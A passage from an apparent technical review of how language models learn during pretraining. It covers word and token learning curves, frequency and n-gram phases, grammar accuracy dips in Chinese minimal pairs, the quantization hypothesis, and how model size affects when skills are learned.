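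For the two models that use only the preceding context, a curve fitted slightly better than a straight line, mostly because of the most frequent words. Chang and Bergen suggest that these words may be near the limit of how early a word can be learned, since none can be learned before training starts, or that the models may be slow to learn function words such as "if" and "of".

Children learn words in a different order. Log-frequency explained 1% of the variance in their ages of acquisition, and all five predictors together explained 43%. Under the frequency prediction, every word needs the same number of exposures. *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (2026) fitted a related model to data from children, in which exposures add up until they reach a word's threshold. The fitted model predicted that children would learn the words between 5 and 254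 months of age, but they actually learned them between 8 and 36 months. A model with accelerating returns predicted 14 to 35 months.

### The plateau at overall frequency

Many of Chang and Bergen's curves moved first toward the word's unigram surprisal instead of falling in one sweep. A word's unigram surprisal is the surprisal it would have if the model predicted it from its frequency and ignored the context. A word that makes up 1% of the text has a unigram surprisal of 6.6 bits in any sentence.

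When a model first learns overall word frequencies, it gets worse at predicting rare words. Any word rarer than one token in 30,004 has a unigram surprisal above the chance level of 14.9 bits. The surprisal curve for "lollipop", for example, rose above chance before it fell.

To check whether this phase was general or limited to some words, Chang and Bergen compared the models' complete predictions on 16,000 passages with several reference distributions. They used the Kullback-Leibler divergence to measure how far the predictions were from each one. All four models approached the unigram distribution early in training, then moved away from it while continuing toward the bigram distribution, in which a word's probability depends only on its immediate neighbors (just the previous word, for the models that read leftward context). They came closest to the bigram distribution somewhat later, then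 moved away from it too.

This order fits the toy model if we treat each kind of statistic as a skill. Overall word frequencies help with every prediction. The fact that "York" often follows "New" helps only after "New", and a pattern that spans five words helps less often still. By the frequency prediction, the language model should learn single-word statistics first and longer patterns later. This is an interpretation, and it doesn't predict when each phase happens. But Chang and Bergen point out that the design of the transformers doesn't favor neighboring words, because these networks have to learn what position means from scratch. The order is therefore more likely to come from the task than from the architecture.

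The two steps make "age of acquisition" harder to define. The table below shows a common word and a rare one at each phase in a model with a vocabulary of 30,004 tokens. The frequencies and final values are illustrative.

| Surprisal in bits | Word at 1 in 100 tokens | Word at 1 in 200,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 14.9 | 14.9 |
| Predicting by overall frequency | 6.6 | 17.6 |
| End of training | 4.4 | 8.0 |
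| Halfway cutoff | 9.6 | 11.4 |

The common word passes its cutoff during the first step, before the model uses context. The rare word moves away from its cutoff during that step and can pass it only in the second. The ages of acquisition of common and rare words therefore correspond to different events, and the definition itself makes the age earlier for common words and later for rare ones. This effect must account for some of the tight relation between age of acquisition and frequency. For example, an LSTM that knew only that "for" makes up at least one token in 800 would count as having learned the word, whose lowest surprisal was also 4.4 bits.

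Ma and colleagues found the same plateaus and judged a single sigmoid unreliable for such curves, so they fitted a double sigmoid, which has a level stretch between its two falls. The double sigmoid is bound to fit better because it has seven parameters rather than four. But extra parameters alone would not produce the close match they found across words between the fitted plateau height and the unigram surprisal, which is calculated separately from word counts.

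Ma and colleagues' main experiment, which tested whether feedback speeds up word learning, shows how much a single acquisition time can leave out. One GPT-2 model learned from text alone. Another spent every fourth step on practice. In these steps, the student and a trained teacher model each completed the same sentence opening, and the student then learned from both versions, with a reward for text that seemed advanced for the student's stage of training. On a set of common words, the model with practice reached the halfway cutoff after about 130 steps and the ordinary one after about 870. When Ma and colleagues averaged over ten cutoffs, from 50% to 95% of the improvement, this sevenfold advantage shrank to 1.7-fold, because feedback sped up the early part of the curve far more than the late part.

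### One million tokens in context

A word's average over hundreds of passages can still hide what happens in each. In *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, Chang, Tu and Bergen (2023) track single tokens in single passages, such as one occurrence of "home". They trained a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters five times on 5.1 billion tokens of web text, with different random starting weights and a different data order each time. They measured the surprisal of a million held-out tokens at 222 checkpoints per run. The gaps between checkpoints widened steadily, from 100 steps to 25,000.

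The phases are visible in the text these models wrote. After 100 steps, 99.8% of the tokens they produced were "the", a comma or a period. After 1,000 steps, 86.5% of their completions contained the phrase "of the first". By step 10,000 they generally wrote coherent sentences. Their predictions most resembled the unigram distribution, which is based on single-word frequencies, at around step 1,000. Their resemblance to distributions based on n-grams, or sequences of n words, peaked later, in order from n = 2 to n = 5.

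Individual curves had too many peaks and dips for a sigmoid, so Chang and colleagues fitted a generalized additive model with 25 segments to each one. From this they took an age of acquisition, again with a halfway cutoff, and a forgettability score, which adds up all the rises in surprisal along the curve and is zero if the curve only falls. They also measured how much each token's curve varied across the five runs.

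The curves differed surprisingly little between runs. For a typical token, the curve from one run was closer to the same token's curve from another run than to 99.93% of the other tokens' curves. The peaks and dips tended to come at similar points in every run, and forgettability scores from different runs correlated at 0.79. Among 269 tokens with very high forgettability but very low final surprisal, 92% had a sudden rise in surprisal of more than 2.5 bits that later reversed. A rise of 2.5 bits means that the probability of the right token fell to less than a fifth of what it had been.

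This meets the standard for contradicting the monotonicity prediction, at least for surprisal, because the drops are larger than noise and recur with a different seed. The recurrence also rules out an accident of the data, such as an unlucky batch, since each run used the text in a different order.

Chang and colleagues also infer that models can learn some things only after others, which would contradict the independence prediction. They reason that if a sudden change comes at the same late point in each run, although the kind of text never changes, something about the model's state at that point must make the change possible. Sudden improvements support this inference less than they seem to, because a rare skill in the multiplicative model also starts late and then rises quickly, with no help from other skills. Drops are better evidence, because a skill in that model cannot weaken by itself.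 When performance on a token falls, some other change in the network must be responsible.

Frequency still strongly influenced when a token's curve first fell. Log-frequency explained 76% of the variance in age of acquisition, less than for whole words, as expected for single noisy cases. It explained only 8% of the variance in forgettability, which reflects whether the curve stays down. The token's predictability from the four tokens before it explained another 15 percentage points of the variance in forgettability, but added almost nothing for age of acquisition.

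A token can also have an early age of acquisition when the model has barely learned it. Chang and colleagues examined 122 tokens that had some of the earliest ages of acquisition despite being extremely improbable given the words before them. Of these, 96% never improved on chance by more than 5%. Their surprisal dipped slightly in the first thousand steps, and for most it then rose far above that minimum. Because the cutoff lies halfway between chance and the lowest surprisal, even this small dip counted as learning.

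### The same phases in other models

GPT-2 and the LSTMs are small and old, so the phases might have been specific to them. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, looked for the same phases in 1,418 checkpoints, including those of Pythia models from 14 million to 12 billion parameters and a published set of GPT-2 models. Michaelov and colleagues also trained 18 new models of about 150 million parameters, six from each of three architectures: the transformer, Mamba (a state-space model, which keeps a running summary of the text) and RWKV (a modern recurrent network). For each of the six seeds, they trained all three architectures on the same text in the same order.

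They tested the checkpoints on words in sentences absent from the training data. For each word, they calculated three simple predictors: its overall frequency, its probability given the four preceding words, and the similarity between its meaning and that of its context. They then used linear regression to estimate each predictor's weight in the model's probabilities.

Every model went through the same three phases. First, the weight of overall frequency rose steeply, while the weight of the five-word statistics stayed near zero or dipped below it. Then the weight of frequency fell as the weight of the five-word statistics rose. In the last phase, both leveled off. Similarity of meaning gained weight early and kept some of it throughout. As in the GPT-2 runs, the models' resemblance to n-grams peaked in order, from one-word to five-word n-grams.

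The three predictors together explained up to 98% of the variance in the models' log-probabilities at the peak of the first phase, when the models did little more than reproduce word frequencies. The share then fell, most in the largest Pythia models, but stayed above half. Larger models also moved further from the single-word statistics, which smaller models kept relying on.

Larger Pythia models generally entered the phases earlier than smaller ones. This counts against the size prediction, especially because the larger models trained at lower peak learning rates, which should have slowed them down. But of the two GPT-2 sizes, the smaller entered the phases earlier. Michaelov and colleagues also found that the number of tokens read explained the timing no better than the number of steps. Models trained on batches of about half a million tokens usually reached each phase in fewer steps than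 Pythia did with batches of two million, though this comparison is loose because the runs also differed in their data and learning rates. In the multiplicative model, a larger batch gives a less noisy estimate of the same slope but does not speed up learning, so steps are the natural measure of training time.

Shirin Abkenar and colleagues reported three phases for word forms as well, based on about 30 short English sentences. In Pythia, the probabilities were flat at first, then climbed, then leveled off between 1 billion and 10 billion tokens, when the models favored the right form by a factor of 30 or more on average. OLMo 3 leveled off between 10 billion and 100 billion tokens. The study used 27 of Pythia's 154 checkpoints, and only three of them fall between 1 billion and 10 billion tokens, so it is uncertain when the climb ended.

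A common word pair sometimes kept the models from choosing the correct form at all. After "This book is", all the models preferred "my" to "mine", even when a following period made "my" ungrammatical. Shirin Abkenar and colleagues attribute this to how often "is my" appears in ordinary text.

They also conclude that models master word forms before meanings. They measure meaning by comparing a word's embedding (the list of numbers that represents it inside the model) at a given checkpoint with its embedding at the end of training. The similarity always peaks at the last checkpoint, whatever the model has learned, which biases the measure toward a late finish. The times at which the two curves start to rise are better evidence. In Pythia, word forms began to improve by about 100 million tokens, and the embeddings began to settle well after 1 billion.

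### Grammar: worse before better

Linguists test a model's grammar with minimal pairs, two nearly identical sentences of which only one is acceptable. The model passes if it gives the acceptable sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2024) built *ZhoBLiMP*, a minimal-pair test for Chinese. It covers 118 types of contrast, more than earlier such tests, grouped into 15 grammatical phenomena, with 300 pairs of each type. The team trained their own models, with Pythia's design, on 3 billion tokens of Chinese books. With five sizes from 14 million to 1.4 billion parameters, three seeds per size and 47 checkpoints per run, they had 705 models to test.

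For most phenomena, accuracy hardly improved over the first 100 million tokens, then rose steeply and flattened at around 1 billion. Learning-rate warm-up exaggerates the steepness. The warm-up lasted for the first tenth of training, or about 300 million tokens, so the learning rate was still increasing when accuracy began to rise steeply.

In at least four phenomena, accuracy fell before it rose. These include *ba*, a word that moves the object of a Chinese sentence in front of the verb, and the use of "any" in sentences like "anyone can go". Psychologists have seen the same pattern in children, who often say "went" correctly, then switch to "goed" after learning the regular past tense, and later return to "went". Liu and colleagues plotted each phenomenon as an average over all 15 models, so the dips are very unlikely to come from a single run.

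No sigmoid can fit a dip, so they used a curve with an extra term:

F(n) = P∞ − (P∞ − P₀) exp(−α n^β) + k u((n − n₀)/s), where u(x) = −x/(1 + x²)

Here n is the amount of training, P₀ is the starting accuracy and P∞ is the final accuracy. Without the last term, this is a Weibull curve that rises from P₀ to P∞. The function u has its minimum, −1/2, at x = 1, so when k is positive the last term adds a dip of depth k/2 at n₀ + s. The formula describes the dip but does not explain it, and it also adds a bump of the same size at n₀ − s, whether or not the data have one.

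The explanation comes from a case study of one contrast in the 410-million-parameter model. Translated word for word, the acceptable sentence is "That man will do what?" and the unacceptable one is "Any man will do what?" In Chinese, as in English, "any" needs a suitable setting, such as a negation, and this kind of question does not provide one. To get the pair right for the right reason, the model must connect the first word with the question word at the end.

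Liu and colleagues split each sentence into the noun phrase ("that man" or "any man") and the rest. For each part, they calculated a margin by subtracting its log-probability in the bad sentence from its log-probability in the good one. A positive margin favors the good sentence, and the model's choice depends on both margins together. The numbers in this table are invented, but their signs follow the order of events in the study.

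| Stage | Margin on noun phrase | Margin on the rest | Sum | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0 | 0 | 0 | a guess |
| Phrase preference learned | −0.3 | 0 | −0.3 | wrong |
| Phrase preference reversed | +0.1 | 0 | +0.1 | right, by a little |
| Link to the question word learned | +0.1 | +0.6 | +0.7 | right |

At the start, both margins are near zero and accuracy is near chance. Within the first million tokens, the model develops a local preference for "any" over "that" before the noun. It has not yet learned to connect "any" to the end of the sentence, so nothing offsets this preference, and the model starts choosing the bad sentence. Between 10 million and 100 million tokens, the local preference reverses. At about 100 million tokens, the model also begins to assign a lower probability to the rest of the sentence after "any man", and accuracy climbs. Liu and colleagues suggest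 that models generally learn what fits within a phrase before what fits across a sentence.

The dip in accuracy exaggerates the change in the model. Accuracy depends only on which sentence in a pair has the higher probability, and all 300 pairs in a set test the same contrast, so a slight preference for "any" can flip most of them together. If every pair's margin moved from exactly zero to −0.01, accuracy would fall from 50% to 0% while the probabilities barely changed. Plotting the average margin next to the accuracy would show how much the model's preference changed.

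Some of the final scores could have the same cause. On sentences with omitted words, the smallest model ended training at 35%, well below chance, while the largest reached 51%. A model that learned a misleading local preference but never the full rule would end up below chance, although the final score alone isn't enough to establish that this happened.

### What counts as one skill

The predicted shape is for the strength of a single skill, and these curves suggest that predicting a word involves more than one. If predicting "lollipop" draws on both its overall frequency and its usual contexts, and each is learned along its own logistic curve, the multiplicative model should produce a double sigmoid, with two steps. But this explanation could fit almost any result, because enough sigmoids added together will fit any curve. It is testable only when something other than the curve determines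 the components in advance, as word counts determine the height of the plateau. A stricter test would be to predict the timing of both steps as well, from how often each kind of statistic is useful, and to check that each step's width is proportional to its midpoint. The published fits can't settle this, because they use the logarithm of the number of training steps and much of the curve's first step falls within warm-up.

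The evidence against the monotonicity prediction is stronger. Surprisal on single tokens rises and falls in the same places across runs, and accuracy on grammar dips. But neither measure is the same as skill strength. A model's probabilities for the next token must add up to 1, so when it learns to expect one continuation, the others lose probability even if no skill has weakened. For example, one of Chang and colleagues' highly forgettable tokens is "lane", which follows "handles tedious tasks so fast" in an advertisement for an app tool named fastlane. A model that learns that sentences often end after "so fast" will give "lane" a lower probability, even though its English has improved.

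That argument does not cover every case, because when Liu and colleagues separated the phrase from the rest of the sentence, the preference within the phrase still formed and then reversed. Michaelov and colleagues found the same pattern on a larger scale, with the weight of overall frequency rising and then falling in every model. This can't happen in the toy model, because only one skill is active on any input and no skill has to correct another. In language, several cues affect the same prediction. Once a model learns a better cue, gradient descent can lower the loss further by reducing the weight of a cruder one that the model had relied on too heavily. The monotonicity prediction can therefore hold only for skills that later learning does not override.

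## Single tokens across the Pythia model sizes

If several skills contribute to predicting one word, it would help to know how many there are and where one ends and the next begins. Michaud and colleagues, who devised the parity puzzle behind the multiplicative model, started from a bold assumption: everything a network learns comes in indivisible pieces. They call these pieces quanta. One quantum might retrieve a fact, and another might continue a numbered list. Their quantization hypothesis has three parts:

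1. A prediction problem such as language splits into a list of quanta, and at any moment a network either has a given quantum or lacks it.
2. Some quanta reduce the loss more than others, and a well-trained network learns the most useful ones first. More parameters or more training only take it further down the list.
3. The frequencies at which text calls for the different quanta follow a power law.

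The multiplicative model keeps the order and the power law but replaces the on-off switch with an S-shaped curve. In both theories, model size only sets how many skills fit.

### How sudden steps add up to a smooth curve

Suppose the k-th quantum helps with a share p of all tokens, where p is proportional to 1/k^(α + 1), and each token needs exactly one quantum. The model's loss on a token is b if it lacks the quantum and a if it has it. Once it has learned the first n quanta, its average loss is

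L = a + (b − a) × (share of tokens that need a quantum beyond the n-th)

The share is a sum over all the remaining quanta. For large n it is close to the area under 1/k^(α + 1) to the right of n, which is proportional to n^(−α). The excess loss, L − a, therefore falls as a power of n, even though the model learns each quantum all at once.

The steps soon become too small to see. With α = 0.083, Michaud and colleagues' estimate for Pythia, the most common quantum is needed for about 8% of tokens and the thousandth for about 0.0045%. Progress is also slow. For 54% of tokens, a model with the first thousand quanta still lacks the quantum it needs, and a model with the first million lacks it for 30%.

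If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to the number of parameters N, and the excess loss falls as N^(−α). If the frequency prediction also holds for quanta, the excess loss falls as training time to the power −α/(α + 1), as in the multiplicative model.

The parity networks followed these rules only roughly. With 500 subtasks, the time to learn a subtask scaled as p^(−0.81) instead of p^(−1), so a subtask 100 times rarer than another took about 42 times as long. Nam and colleagues found times proportional to 1/p in their small transformer, but with five skills and a much narrower range of frequencies. Michaud and colleagues don't explain the deviation, but they trained with Adam, whose rescaled steps may have sped up learning of the rare subtasks. The exponent for network size also differed from the prediction, and they suggest that size may affect how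 well training works as well as how much a network can learn.

### Ten million tokens and seven models

For language, Michaud and colleagues used the seven Pythia models with 19 million to 6.4 billion non-embedding parameters. They ran the fully trained models on about 10 million tokens from the Pile's test set and recorded the loss on every token.

The average loss of the six smaller models fell as a power law in model size, with an exponent of 0.083. At that rate, a tenfold larger model has a 17% lower loss. The 6.4-billion-parameter model did not fit the trend, so the estimate excludes it. Because there was only one training run per size, the misfit could equally be due to the model's size or to chance variation in that run.

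Other theories also predict this power law, so the losses on individual tokens are more informative. In the Pythia models, losses near zero were by far the most common, and their share grew with model size, but the remaining losses were spread out. The losses would have clustered around two values if each token needed one quantum that a model either had or lacked, and all quanta reduced the loss equally. Tokens with losses of roughly 5 to 10 bits contributed most of the average loss.

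The team then plotted the loss on single tokens against model size. The loss dropped at one particular size for some tokens, but fell at several sizes for most. They described this difference with two terms from genetics. A monogenic trait, such as cystic fibrosis, depends on one gene, and the prediction of a monogenic token likewise depends on a single quantum. The prediction of a polygenic token depends on many quanta, and each new one lowers the loss a little. Tokens can fall anywhere between the two extremes.

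Michaud and colleagues point out that these terms presuppose the hypothesis. A gradual curve could mean many small quanta, or equally that the model learns gradually and has no quanta. If sharp curves count as one quantum and smooth curves as many, no single curve can contradict the theory. Michaud and colleagues call universal discreteness probably their riskiest assumption and allow that a smooth process may be the simpler explanation.

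They also warn that a sharp drop may be noise, because each curve has only seven points, each from one training run. A token whose loss happened to be high in the three smallest models and low in the other four would look monogenic. Among 10 million tokens, a coincidence that affects one in 10,000 would still produce a thousand such curves. Training each size several times and averaging the losses would show which drops are real.

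### Searching for quanta inside a model

Michaud and colleagues grouped tokens by their gradients to find quanta without relying on the shape of a curve. A token's gradient measures how its loss would change with a small change in each weight, so the model probably uses the same mechanism to predict tokens with similar gradients. They applied this method to the smallest Pythia model, using 10,000 tokens that it predicted confidently and correctly. They excluded tokens that it could get right by copying a repeated phrase.

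Many of the resulting clusters made sense. Most contained a single token that followed similar contexts, but one contained different numbers, each the next in a numerical sequence.

The third part of the hypothesis predicts that cluster size falls with rank, with a slope of about −1.08 on logarithmic axes given Pythia's exponent. The measured slope was −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2. But on the parity task, where the true slope was −1.4, the same method gave about −1.1. That error of 0.3 is larger than the 0.16 gap between the predicted and measured slopes for Pythia, so the measurement can't confirm the prediction, and the frequencies of quanta in real text remain unmeasured.

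Comparing the two scaling exponents gives another rough check. If α is 0.083, the loss should fall over training steps with an exponent of about 0.077, but the exponents measured from Pythia's training curves were between 0.037 and 0.06. The simplest version of the theory therefore does not match both exponents, although Pythia's changing learning rate complicates the comparison.

### A curve over sizes and a curve over steps

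Michaud and colleagues' token curves compare finished models of different sizes, whereas the learning curves in the previous sections show one model at different times in training. A sudden rise with model size does not imply a sudden rise during training, or vice versa.

For example, suppose a skill starts at 1% of its full strength and follows a logistic curve in two models. The curve's midpoint is at step 200,000 in the smaller model and step 100,000 in the larger one. Both runs end at step 143,000, as Pythia's do. By then the skill is at 21% of full strength in the smaller model and 88% in the larger one. On a size curve, the ability seems to appear between the two sizes. Yet both models were learning it gradually, and the smaller one's training ended before it reached the midpoint. We can't tell from a size curve whether a model is too small for a skill or just slow to learn it.

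Checkpoints from models of several sizes can separate the two cases. Before Pythia came out, Xia, Artetxe and colleagues (2022), in *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales*, studied checkpoints of Meta's OPT models at six sizes from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. Their tests included six tasks on which finished models do poorly up to some critical size and much better beyond it. During training, accuracy on these tasks fluctuated a good deal but grew gradually, and the jump appeared only when finished models were compared.

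### Three ways to line up the models

Whether larger models take off earlier or later can depend on how time is measured. Suppose a model with 1 billion parameters learns to predict some token after reading 40 billion tokens, and a model with 10 billion parameters learns it after 20 billion. The larger model needed half as many tokens. But the computation used in training is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, so the larger model needed about five times as much computation. And if both models had the same average loss when they learned the token, they learned it at the same point as measured by loss.

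Xia and colleagues made all three comparisons using average accuracy on 74 multiple-choice tasks. They measured held-out loss as perplexity, the exponential of the average surprisal. A perplexity of 8 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens.

| Horizontal axis | What it would mean if the curves coincided | Result for the OPT models |
|---|---|---|
| Steps or tokens | Size has no effect on progress | Larger models ahead |
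| Compute | Faster learning exactly pays for the higher cost per token | Smaller models ahead, except the very smallest |
| Held-out loss | Models with equal loss have equal abilities | Curves largely overlap |

Only the comparison by steps bears directly on the size prediction. The larger OPT models were ahead in that comparison, but this doesn't by itself contradict the prediction, because a model with more skills would also have a higher average accuracy at the same step. A skill contradicts the prediction if both models learn it but the larger one learns it sooner.

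Single tokens give some evidence of that. Xia and colleagues tracked about 102,000 tokens from 50 books and classified each as improving, getting worse or level. After a tenth of training, tokens that had leveled off in the 1.3-billion-parameter model had also leveled off in the larger models, but tokens that had leveled off in the 175-billion-parameter model were still improving in smaller ones. These were mostly prepositions, punctuation and other easy cases, which a small model has the capacity to learn. After the same amount of text, the larger model seems to have finished learning them while the smaller ones had not.

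Differences in the learning rate don't explain this lead. The 13-billion model, for instance, had a peak learning rate one-sixth as high as the 125-million model's. Its batches were also eight times as large, so it took one-eighth as many steps to train on the same number of tokens. At those peak rates, its learning rate summed over all steps was only about a forty-eighth of the smaller model's.

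The overlap by loss is partly automatic because held-out loss is an average over tokens, so any large group of typical tokens will tend to follow it. A group with an unusual history is a better test. The 1.3-billion model got worse at predicting some tokens after the first tenth of training. All the larger models got worse at predicting the same tokens and then improved, at matching levels of loss. Only the 1.3-billion model departed from this pattern. Xia and colleagues chose these tokens because that model got worse at predicting them, so chance fluctuations in it probably account for some of the difference.

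They also found text to which models of different sizes gave clearly different probabilities even when their held-out loss was the same. They generated this text by choosing words to which the 125-million-parameter model gave more probability than the 30-billion-parameter model did. The passages were grammatical but odd, such as "the sun was setting and the sun was falling". All the models first got better at predicting them, and then the larger models got worse while the smallest did not change. Two models with equal average loss may therefore have learned different things.

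### Earlier takeoff at a similar loss

In a more controlled experiment, Daniels, Davis and colleagues (2025) measured takeoff itself. In *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall*, they trained small transformers on artificial series in which each item is a list of five numbers. A fixed rule, different for each series, turns one item into the next. The training data interleaved segments from several series, with an arbitrary label at the start of each segment. When a label reappeared, the model had to resume that label's series where it had stopped.

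The first item after a returning label is hard to predict because only the label identifies the series. For the second item, the model can also use the first item to identify the series. In the main model, the error on the first item stayed high for more than 10 million training examples and then fell sharply. By then, the error on the second had been falling for a long time. Daniels and colleagues stripped the network down to the connections each prediction needed and found 200 for the first item and 40 for the second, with none in common. This is unusually direct evidence for separate units of skill, though it comes from a network built for one puzzle.

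Even neighboring tokens in one answer can depend on different skills. OLMo 2 7B showed a similar pattern on a test of 100 Spanish sentences to translate into English. The prompts gave two solved examples with "X" and "Y" in place of the language names. Accuracy on the first token of the translation jumped at around step 50,000, while accuracy on the second was higher and improved more gradually. The gap disappeared when the prompts named the languages, so the model could already begin a translation but could not yet infer the task from the examples.

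To compare sizes, Daniels and colleagues trained four models on artificial series, with 212,000, 701,000, 2.4 million and 10.7 million parameters. They counted recall of the first item as learned when its error fell below a cutoff they chose by eye. Larger models reached this cutoff after fewer examples, both for series that change by a rule and for a simpler kind that repeats one item forever.

Differences in learning rate and batch size between the models could have distorted the result, but they favored the small models. For series with a changing rule, the largest model took off first even though the smallest model's learning rate, summed over the same number of examples, was about 3.5 times the largest model's.

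The takeoffs occurred at similar held-out losses. In one set of runs, all four models began to recall the first item at a loss of about 0.065. In the other, three models took off at similar losses, and the smallest took off at a loss about 0.02 higher. As with OPT, larger models went through the same stages with less training.

### Ten seeds per size

The comparisons so far mostly rest on one training run per size. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) adds nine Pythia training runs at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters, for a total of ten seeds per size. Each new run uses different random initial weights and a different data order.

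The broad timing hardly varied between seeds or sizes. Accuracy on the easier multiple-choice tests began to improve at around step 1,000. The team also trained probes, simple classifiers that predict linguistic information, such as parts of speech, from a model's internal activity. The probes' scores climbed between about step 1,000 and step 10,000 at every size. Larger models ended with higher scores, but the scores followed nearly the same course, with an average correlation of 0.99 between sizes. Induction heads also form at about the same point in training across Pythia sizes.

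This is the best evidence for the size prediction, but it is coarse. The accuracy tests used checkpoints at steps 1,000, 3,000 and 13,000 and then every 10,000, so one model could learn twice as fast as another without the difference showing. A correlation over all of training also changes little when the curves shift modestly in time. And the early rise overlaps with Pythia's learning-rate warm-up, when a model that needs four times as much summed learning rate reaches the same point in only twice as many steps.

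Single answers varied much more between seeds than averages did. van der Wal and colleagues measured how often two seeds chose the same answer using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000, when the models were mostly making the same mistakes, and then settled near 0.5. On a four-choice test with evenly spread answers, a kappa of 0.5 means that two seeds agree on about 63% of the questions, even though they differ only in chance events of training.

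Scoring answers exaggerates the variation, and Chang and colleagues found much closer agreement in the surprisal of single tokens. But their models were all the same size, and similar learning curves don't guarantee that a particular drop in loss between two sizes is real. The ten seeds allow the check that Michaud and colleagues asked for, at least up to 410 million parameters. Van der Wal and colleagues analyzed benchmarks and probes, so the check on single-token losses is still to be done.

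Two of the ten 410-million-parameter runs had sudden spikes in loss and finished with unusually low accuracy. Anyone who had trained only one of those two would have seen a dip in the size curve at 410 million parameters and might have attributed it to model size. At the smaller sizes, accuracy normally fell between steps 10,000 and 100,000. Earlier research attributes such declines to small models' limited internal representations. If so, size affects whether a model keeps what it has learned, which neither the quantization hypothesis nor the multiplicative model allows for.

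### Does size change the timing?

The first half of the size prediction, that smaller models lack some of the rarer skills, is plausible but hard to confirm from finished models, since a missing skill might have appeared with more training. The second half, that size does not affect when a model learns a skill, looks wrong as a general rule. Larger networks began improving rapidly earlier in the recall experiment, larger OPT models finished learning easy tokens earlier, and larger Pythia models generally entered Michaelov and colleagues' phases of learning earlier. The similar timing in PolyPythias limits how large the effect can be for broad linguistic abilities in small models, but does not rule it out. Michaud and colleagues concede that larger networks learn more efficiently in practice, while in their theory size only lets a network hold more skills.

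The multiplicative model can account for an effect of size in two ways. The first is that a skill may start out stronger in a larger network. A larger network might express the skill through several pairs of weights, so that the skill's strength R is the sum of the pairs' products. If the two weights in each pair start out equal, the extra pairs raise the initial strength but leave the growth equation unchanged. With ten times as many pairs, each as strong as before, a skill that would have started at 0.1% of its target starts at 1%. It then reaches its midpoint in a third fewer steps, and the width of its curve in steps stays the same.

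A larger model may also learn at a higher rate. Because Adam rescales each weight's step, an output that depends on more weights can change faster at the same learning rate. In that case, increasing the model's size multiplies r, and the midpoint and width shrink by the same factor.

A higher rate would also explain why the models' curves line up when plotted against loss. If a larger model learns every skill twice as fast, its state at step 10,000 matches the smaller model's state at step 20,000, including the average loss. The curves would then coincide until the smaller model reached the limit of its capacity. But almost any theory in which models of all sizes learn the same things in the same order predicts this overlap, so it does not favor multiplicative learning over the others.

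Fitted curves could separate the two explanations. A researcher would fit the same tokens in two models trained with the same learning-rate schedule, use several seeds for each, and compare midpoints and widths. A head start would make the midpoints earlier without changing the widths, while a higher rate would reduce both. If the ratio between the two models' midpoints varied widely from token to token, neither explanation would be enough, because both assume that size speeds up all skills alike.

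## A million token trajectories fitted with sigmoids

To compare midpoints with widths, researchers need many tokens, each with its own fitted curve. In *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, Pingjie Wang, Peiru Yang and colleagues at Dots Studio, part of the Chinese social-media company Xiaohongshu, fitted sigmoids to the losses of about a million tokens, each in its own passage.

The paper considers three explanations for why a language model's average loss falls as a power law. The power law could come from the training process as a whole, for example from noise or the learning-rate schedule. Each token's loss could itself fall as a power law. Or the loss on different tokens could drop at different times, and the spread of those times could produce the power law. The paper favors the last explanation. In three runs with different random seeds, the loss on a given token dropped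 at about the same point, so noise is an unlikely cause. The sample curves in the paper stay level, drop within a limited stretch of training and level off again, which doesn't look like a power law.

Chang and colleagues had also found that single-token curves recur across runs, but they judged the curves too bumpy for a sigmoid. Wang and colleagues use one anyway, as a simple way to locate the largest drop in a noisy curve. They say they are not claiming that the dynamics are exactly logistic.

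### From one token to the total loss

The fitted curve is the usual four-parameter logistic, written for a falling loss:

y = L + Δ / (1 + exp(r (t − m)))

Here L is the loss after the drop and Δ is the size of the drop. Wang and colleagues call the midpoint m the token's learning time and the rate r its sharpness. They allow Δ to be negative, so they can also fit curves to tokens whose loss rises during training.

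The slope of the curve shows how fast the loss is falling. It is close to zero on both plateaus and forms a hump in between, which they call a learning pulse. The area under the pulse is Δ, and its height at the midpoint is Δr/4. If a token's loss falls from 6 bits to 2 bits with r = 0.001 per step, its pulse is about 4,400 steps wide and peaks at 0.001 bits per step. If the same drop took ten times as long, the pulse would be ten times wider and a tenth as high.

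The average loss falls at a rate equal to the average of all these pulses. Wang and colleagues then make a simplification. They shift every pulse so that its center is at zero and average them to get one shared pulse, g. They also record the distribution of learning times, p(m). If every token's pulse looks like g, the rate at which the average loss falls is

−dL_avg/dt ≈ ∫ p(m) g(t − m) dm

This operation, called a convolution, places a copy of the shared pulse at each token's learning time and adds up the copies. For instance, if 2% of tokens have their midpoints within some stretch of training and the average drop is 2 bits, the average loss falls by about 0.04 bits over that stretch. The formula separates two possible sources of the power law, the timing of the drops and their shape.

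### The runs and what they found

The team trained more than 110 models, the largest with 6 billion parameters, on an in-house mixture of Chinese and English text, mathematics, books, papers and code. They applied the same analysis to training steps, amount of data and model size.

| Horizontal axis | What they trained | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Training steps | A 1.5-billion-parameter model on 300 billion tokens, tested at many checkpoints | One main run, plus two to compare seeds |
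| Data | A small mixture-of-experts model (which uses only some of its weights for each token) on 1 billion to 35 billion tokens | 50 |
| Model size, measured as computation per token | Models of different sizes, each on 10 billion tokens | About 60 |

Only the run over training steps is directly relevant to the multiplicative model, because each point on the data and size axes comes from a separately tuned and trained model. A drop between two sizes is therefore ambiguous in the same way as a drop in the Pythia size curves.

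On all three axes, learning times had a heavy-tailed distribution that roughly followed a power law, with the loss dropping early for many tokens and later for progressively fewer. The sum of the fitted curves stayed close to the measured validation loss. Replacing each token's pulse with the shared pulse also reproduced the rate at which the loss fell, with an R² between 0.955 and 0.988 in small dense models, which use all their weights for every token.

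As expected, tokens that are common in the training data had earlier learning times on average than rare ones. This downward trend was clear across the whole range of frequencies, apart from small fluctuations, but it is a much weaker result than a slope of −1 would be. A token's own frequency is a poor measure of how often the pattern needed to predict it occurs. For example, a comma may be easy to predict after "however" and hard to predict in a legal citation, but it counts as the same common token in both.

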